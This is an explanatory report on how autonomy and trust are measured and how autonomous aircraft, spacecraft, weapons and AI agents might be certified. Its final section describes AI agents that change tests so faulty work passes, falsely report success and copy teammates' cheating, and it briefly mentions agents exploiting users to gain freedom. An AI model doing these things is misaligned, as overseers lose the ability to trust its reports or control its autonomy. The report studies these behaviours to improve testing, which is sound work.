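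*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system works. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and compares the predicted flight path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

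The engineers followed three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and they would soon do so and lose its protection if it interrupted their missions.

To define an unwanted activation, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The engineers concluded that a recovery is a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. But an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react reliably to a warning, so any warning that leaves enough time to react will come early enough to be a nuisance. Only an automatic recovery can start late enough to avoid being a nuisance and still prevent a crash.

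This is a better argument for a high level of automation than a general preference for autonomy, because it rests on two measured times. The people who built and tested the system were also asked for the highest level they would be comfortable with on Sheridan and Verplank's list, and 80% of 15 engineers and 65% of the test pilots chose level 7, where the machine acts and then reports.

The engineers also marked their trust on a graph against the system's capability. On average, they ended up trusting it slightly less than they thought it deserved. The graph measures calibration only loosely, because the same person estimates both trust and capability. One engineer, asked about the pilots, marked separate points for trust that the system would save the aircraft and trust that it wouldn't interfere with the mission.

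Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust in the system. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. But Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before.

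Test pilots knew the system unusually well, so researchers also followed ordinary F-16 pilots. After the first year of interviews, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and tended to blame its faults on hardware. An activation didn't seem to harm a pilot's reputation. This was reassuring because some in the Air Force had believed that crashes into the ground weed out weak pilots, a belief described in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues). The longitudinal study also found that the arrows could change how pilots fly.

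Auto GCAS saved its first F-16 over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Popular Science reported that in 2020 the system saved two pilots who had passed out over Nevada. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and in December 2026 NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel would soon install it on its F-16s.

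The saves of unconscious pilots are strong evidence because those pilots would almost certainly have died, whereas a conscious pilot might have pulled up in time. The total also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and flights on which pilots had turned it off. The Air Force's figure that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes comes from past accidents, which happened before pilots could change how they flew in response to it.

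The measures of autonomy and trust give very different pictures of this one system.

| Measure | Likely result for Auto GCAS | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's list | Level 7 during a recovery | The pilot flies the rest of the time |
| SAE's levels, if they covered aircraft | Level 0, because it intervenes only in an emergency | It takes complete control |
| NIST's three axes | Simple mission, difficult environment, almost no human help | How rarely it acts |
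| Neglect time | A whole flight | It needs no attention partly because it does so little |
| CMSD | S3/M7/D3 | Whether its predictions are accurate |
| General trust questionnaire | One score | The difference between saving the aircraft and staying out of the way |
| Reliance in the logs | Share of flights with the system on | Whether pilots take more risks because it is on |
| Comparison with the better member alone | None, since it can't fly a mission | Everything about the team |

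None of these results would have given the Air Force a reason to install it. The useful measurements were the two times, the number of unwanted activations and the number of crashes.

If the system fails while the pilot is unconscious, the aircraft crashes as it would have without the system. Failure makes things worse mainly if pilots have started flying lower because they expect a rescue, although the lumberjack effect predicts that such a highly automated system will do great harm when it fails. The Air Force could check whether pilots are flying lower by comparing their altitudes in similar training missions with the arrows displayed and hidden.

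## What certification needs from these measures

The Air Force could judge Auto GCAS by counting crashes because it had decades of earlier F-16 flights and crashes for comparison. An authority certifying a new drone or AI agent has no such history. AIAA names safety assurance as one of the two most critical gaps in research on autonomous aerospace systems, and measures of autonomy and trust fill only part of that gap.

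In certification, a measure can determine how much evidence an applicant must provide, serve as evidence itself, or limit how people may use the system. With a dam, the number of people who live downstream determines how thoroughly engineers inspect it, pressure readings are evidence that it will hold, and a mark on the wall shows how high the water may rise. It would be a mistake to offer the number of people downstream as evidence that the dam is strong, and the drone company makes a similar mistake if it offers "level 4" as evidence of safety.

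### Deciding how much evidence to require

A system's level of autonomy can reasonably guide how much evidence to require, because a system that acts without approval can do harm before anyone steps in. EASA uses its AI levels this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) does the same for AI agents that organisations build for their own use. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how many people a mistake could affect and whether anyone could undo it. An agent goes into the highest of three risk tiers if it scores 3 on any dimension, or if it operates at Feng and colleagues' level 5, where the user can only watch or switch it off. The lowest tier requires documentation and activity logs, while the highest adds checks such as validation by an outside party.

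Liu and colleagues also average the twelve scores, but under their published rules the average never determines an agent's tier. Any 3 puts an agent in the top tier, and a 2 without a 3 puts it in the middle. That leaves only agents with all 1s, whose average is always 1. Little is lost by ignoring the average, because the scores are ranks, and using the highest one avoids arithmetic that ranks can't support. This method does treat a 3 for data sensitivity as equal to a 3 for irreversible actions, but if they aren't equal, the result is usually some unnecessary testing.

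A worse problem is that the person filling in the form chooses the agent's autonomy level, so a developer who wants fewer checks has a reason to choose a low one. The authority can remove much of this temptation by making the declared level binding, so that a developer who declares level 2 is not allowed to run the agent above it.

### Why operators' trust can't show that a system is safe

Operators rarely see the failures that matter most. Suppose one model of drone crashes once per 10,000 flight hours and another once per 100,000. An operator who has supervised the first for 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of never having seen a crash, and for the second the chance is 99%. Most operators of either drone have seen no crashes, so they have no reason to trust the two differently, although the first crashes ten times as often. A hundred operators together have 100,000 hours of experience,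 enough to tell the drones apart, but the crash log already provides that evidence and the operators' feelings add little to it.

Using trust as evidence can also be circular. People trust an airliner partly because an authority has certified it. If the authority then counted that trust in the airliner's favour, it would be relying partly on its own earlier decision.

Operators notice things that logs don't record, such as a confusing display or a near miss. Their reports are valuable because investigators can check each one, which they can't do with an average trust score.

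The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction. Under its 2025 guidebook, testers measure the system's trustworthiness, including its ability to report problems it can't handle, while military leaders manage people's trust through education and training.

Trust matters when the safety argument depends on what a person will do. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, call over-reliance *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*. If the drone company argues that operators will catch the cracks its software misses in low sun, misuse would undermine the argument, because operators who trust the software too much won't look. Disuse can undermine a safety argument even when the system has good test results, because the system protects nobody if operators have turned it off.

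A trust measure can test an assumption about operators and show whether training works. The authority could require the company to show trainees the software's typical errors, then check whether their estimates of its accuracy move closer to the accuracy recorded in the logs. Patriot crews never had such training, although the Army already knew about the misclassifications.

The instruments are still weak even for this purpose. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing with armed drones and a four-legged robot. They wrote their own questionnaire because general ones don't cover the stresses of battle. One question was whether soldiers would prefer the AI or a fellow soldier for tasks such as providing covering fire. A factor analysis of data from three of the events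 produced four factors. One concerned following the mission plan, one the danger of the device, and one how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, and the researchers concluded that this version might not clearly measure trust. Some questions also covered two things at once.

One of the live-fire exercises ended when all three drones had broken. Mezzacappa and colleagues call this an important data point on soldiers' trust, but for a certifying authority it matters more as direct evidence about the drones.

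### Two ladders for a docking satellite

Hobbs and colleagues started from NASA's technology readiness levels, which rank a technology from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in missions). Those levels are based on the implicit assumption that a person with values and common sense is in control, so the group proposed two scales for autonomous spacecraft, one for the readiness of the autonomy and one for trust.

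| Level | Readiness of the autonomy | Who finds its performance acceptable and understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea, no code | The designer finds the concept acceptable |
| 2 | Research code runs on simplified models | The designer understands its performance |
| 3 | A prototype works in a basic simulation | A tester |
| 4 | All algorithms are coded and tested in a few scenarios | A tester, in varied conditions, including some that could cause errors |
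| 5 | Works in real time with highly realistic inputs | An operator, in simulation |
| 6 | Qualified code runs on suitable hardware, with normal and abnormal inputs | An operator, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in space or in close to the same conditions | An operator, in the real environment |
| 8 | The finished system has passed all formal tests | An operator, in varied conditions, including some known to cause errors |
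| 9 | Proven in missions for several programmes | The whole community of operators |

Their worked example is a satellite that docks with another, steered by a neural network that learned by trial and error. At level 2, the network moves a single point in a simplified simulation. At level 3, the designers add prototypes of a separate safety system that can keep the network within limits. By level 5, machines on the ground stand in for the spacecraft. At level 7, a real satellite in orbit practises with a target simulated on a computer on Earth, so they can't collide. At level 8, two real satellites meet. Before each phase of the approach, the moving satellite computes its planned actions and requests permission from its operators. After it docks, the operators move it away and try again from another angle or in different light.

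On the parallel trust ladder, an operator accepts the system's performance on the ground equipment at level 5, on the flight hardware at level 6, and for a few planned tasks in orbit at level 7. At level 9, operators everywhere accept the system and ask for it.

NASA built up trust in a similar way with AEGIS, software that lets Mars rovers choose which rocks to examine. Engineers first sent it to the rover Opportunity in December 2009. The rover had been on Mars for almost six years and had finished its main mission, so the team could accept more risk. Operators gradually let the software plan more of the steps before they let it act. Curiosity has used it routinely since May 2016, and the next rover, Perseverance, had it from the start of its mission.

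One advantage of the trust ladder over a questionnaire score is that level 8 requires operators to have seen the system in conditions known to cause errors. The drone company's score of 4.2 could come from people who had only flown in good conditions. But level 9, which requires universal acceptance, is a poor target because one stubborn operator could block it, and a manager who needed it could pressure that operator into agreeing.

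Hobbs and colleagues plot the two ladders against each other. High trust with low readiness indicates overconfidence, and the reverse indicates underconfidence. This works for large gaps, such as 8 against 2. A small gap, such as 6 against 5, is meaningful only if the steps on the two ladders match, and they don't always. At level 4, for instance, the trust ladder requires a tester to have seen varied conditions, while the readiness ladder requires only a small number of scenarios.

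The readiness ladder also needs editing. Its software entry for level 7 repeats the one for level 3, which describes early prototypes, even though level 6 code already has to meet every standard for flight. This alone could lead two careful raters to disagree about a level 7 system. Hobbs and colleagues call the levels a starting point and ask for reports from people who try them. Neither ladder includes a failure rate, and for now they seem most useful for planning which test comes next.

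### Certificates for tasks and ceilings on autonomy

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes *task-based certification*, which certifies a machine task by task, much as a pilot qualifies for one type of aircraft, then for flying by instruments, and so on. Testers divide a mission into tasks and subtasks, set measures for each, such as accuracy, time and safety, and run the system through realistic scenarios that include unexpected events. They certify the system only for tasks on which it has proved trustworthy enough. It can start work on those and gain others as it improves.

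This suits systems that do some tasks better than others. The inspection drones could be certified to follow a route and to judge photographs taken at noon, but not those taken in low sun. The certificate would limit the drones to the approved uses, with the test results as evidence.

The comparison with people has limits, though, because one test predicts less about a machine than about a person. An examiner who watches a pilot land in a moderate crosswind can infer a good deal about other landings, because people's skills fail in familiar ways. A machine that passes the same test may still fail on a wet runway that reflects the lights. The guidebook warns that components whose workings nobody can inspect perform unpredictably in untested scenarios. A machine therefore needs more scenarios per task than a person does, and writing realistic ones is slow and expensive. Judging the results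 of complex decisions also remains partly subjective.

A system that passes each task separately may still be unable to combine them. The guidebook pairs task-based certification with tests of whole missions, in which the system works alongside people and other machines.

Feng and colleagues propose a different limit for AI agents. Their *autonomy certificate* sets the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, runs its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and their agents can then read.

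A ceiling of this kind specifies how the agent will involve people, but it doesn't show that the agent is good at its job. It may not make the agent much less dangerous, either. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so only after a user approves. If the user can approve with one click, the risks are similar. They also ask how to keep users from approving everything without thought, and how to detect an agent that exploits such users to gain more freedom. Until someone answers those questions, an authority should count a level 4 ceiling as a safeguard only if it can confirm from logs that users refuse bad requests.

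### How long a system must run without failing

The most direct evidence of safety is a long run without failures, and the length needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−pT). To show with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *p*, testers make the run long enough that a system as bad as *p* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of getting through it:

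e^(−pT) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for *T* gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / p

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per 10,000 hours on average, testers have to run it for about 30,000 hours without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For 99% confidence, they have to run it for about 46,000 hours without a failure.

Five drones that each fly eight hours a day would collect 30,000 hours in 750 days. But if the failure is an operator overlooking a hovering drone, the hours have to be counted for the team as a whole. One operator with five drones provides only eight team-hours a day, so collecting 30,000 would take more than ten years.

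A good system can easily fail this test. A drone that averages one failure per 20,000 hours fails half as often as the requirement allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of finishing 30,000 hours without a failure. Reliability is even harder to show for rare events such as docking. A satellite could reach level 9 on the readiness ladder after ten successful dockings in a row, which show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 26%.

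For cars, the numbers are far larger. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they do better than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo said in February 2026 that its driverless taxis had driven nearly 200 million miles, and its growing fleet has probably passed 275 million since.

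That doesn't settle the matter, because the national rate includes deaths in which the other driver was at fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. Counting that death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Leaving it out would be fair only if the benchmark also left out such deaths. Waymo's taxis also work mainly in cities, while the national rate includes country roads and motorways. A comparison based on less serious crashes needs far fewer miles. If human drivers on the same streets have an injury crash once per million miles, 3 million miles without one are enough to show that the cars do better.

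### When the software changes

The calculation also assumes that the system being approved is the same one that accumulated the operating hours. Driverless cars get new software often, so many versions contribute to their millions of miles. If every update reset the count to zero, a company that updated its cars monthly would have to drive 275 million miles each month. But if updates never reset the count, a company could build its record with safe software and then install an unsafe version.

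Authorities need a rule between these extremes. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires testers to check after each software change that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where possible. Testers also look for new *operating states*, meaning new conditions the weapon can be in. Each new state may need its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. Feng and colleagues would require developers to renew an agent's certificate when its tools or surroundings change, with a quicker procedure for minor updates.

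Minor changes are harder to identify in software that learns. Correcting a label on the operator's screen doesn't affect the crack detector, but retraining the detector on 100 new photographs could change its result for any photograph. After retraining, most of the old evidence about crack detection no longer applies, but the evidence about flying can still be used if the two programs are separate.

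The Department of Defense also suggests plotting failures over time and projecting the trend, as engineers do for hardware. This makes some use of older versions' records. But most models that project failures this way ignore changes in the environment, and the latest version could still be worse than the one before it even if the trend is falling.

Mathematical proof avoids some of the waiting. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis describes a NASA project that modelled a pilot and an automated co-pilot as a team and verified safety properties of the pair, including what happens when the pilot responds late. When the engineers added a function that learns how early a pilot wants a warning about an unreliable sensor, they proved that the new version met each of the co-pilot's requirements. A computer can repeat such proofs after an update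 in far less time than a fleet needs to fly 30,000 hours. But the proofs cover only the model and don't apply if real pilots respond later than it allows, so someone still has to measure the pilots.

### Rules without a scale

Directive 3000.09 does not use levels of autonomy. Senior officials must approve any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, both before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless an exemption applies. As Lawfare explains, the policy does not ban any particular type of weapon and only determines which ones need the extra review.

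The strongest reason to avoid a numerical threshold is that people aim for the number itself. The guidebook cites Goodhart's law and adds that a threshold such as a limit on computing power encourages developers to build systems that stay just below it. All the measures in certification can be gamed in a similar way. A company that needs 30,000 clean hours can fly them on calm days, and one that needs a minimum trust score can make its drones more polite. If the threshold is instead an act, such as selecting and engaging a target, nobody can avoid it by adjusting a setting by one point, and it stays relevant when the technology changes.

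Designers may still find a loophole. A weapon counts as only semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator who selects "all vehicles in this valley" has arguably selected a group, even though the weapon makes most of the choices.

The words are also open to interpretation. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asks whether "select" means anything more than "detect". A former Pentagon official writes in War on the Rocks that people outside the department took the 2012 version as a sign that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many inside thought it prohibited them. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than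 overhauling them.

Critics of such rules object more convincingly that an auditor can't check a judgement nobody has defined. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Two reviewers who disagree about what is appropriate can't use the phrase to settle which of them is wrong.

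In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law meant to fix this without a scale. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also set up a central record of failures and near misses.

An inspector can check most of that list with a yes or no. But deciding what is "adequate" still takes judgement, and a stop button satisfies the wording even if the operator has only half a second to press it. Checking also requires staff, and the Pentagon office that would test these weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

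The directive's approach works well for deciding which weapons need scrutiny, but less well for deciding when the evidence is good enough. Reviewers could supply the missing numbers for each weapon before testing starts, such as a maximum rate of misidentified targets in stated conditions. The weapon's developer would still aim at that number, but developers of other weapons could not tailor their designs to it.

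### Agents that cheat, alone and together

Certifying an AI agent requires a kind of evidence that certifying a drone doesn't, because an agent can report success on a task it has not done. For example, it might change a test so that its faulty program passes. An authority that relied on such an agent's own reports would overestimate the agent on the other measures.

Testers can measure this directly. Suppose they put three agents through the same 25 scenarios many times and count the runs in which each one cheats. The last column below assumes that the runs are independent.

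| Hypothetical agent | Runs in which it cheats | Chance of ten runs without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% |
| B | 5% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 0.1% |

Such rates measure trustworthiness rather than trust, and they can serve all three purposes in certification. A high rate is a reason to demand more evidence, a low rate is evidence of honesty, and either can be used to limit which tasks an agent may do without someone checking the result. Rates, unlike levels, can also be used to calculate the risk over many runs. Even agent A has about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 such runs.

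An authority still couldn't copy the figures into a certificate. The rate in 25 test scenarios may differ from the rate in office work, and a developer can train a model to behave well in known scenarios. The authority would need its own secret scenarios, as Feng and colleagues propose for autonomy certificates. To show at 95% confidence that an agent cheats in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, the authority would need about 3,000 runs without any cheating.

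Those runs would test the agent alone, but companies increasingly use agents in groups, where they might copy one another. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of runs when it works alone, but in 40% after it sees a teammate cheat and have the work accepted. Testing it alone would reveal only the 1% rate.

A certificate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a group. Liu and colleagues assign a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member, so a group of low-risk agents gets the lowest tier no matter how readily they copy one another. The failure-free calculation also overlooks copying, because it assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If agents copy one another, an hour of failure-free work by 100 connected agents is weaker evidence than 100 separate hours.

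The authority could test for this by planting an agent that cheats in view of the others and counting how many copy it. If many do, it could refuse to certify the group, or certify it only if the agents can't see one another's work. It could also repeat the test with the planted cheat rejected, to see whether this keeps the others from copying it.
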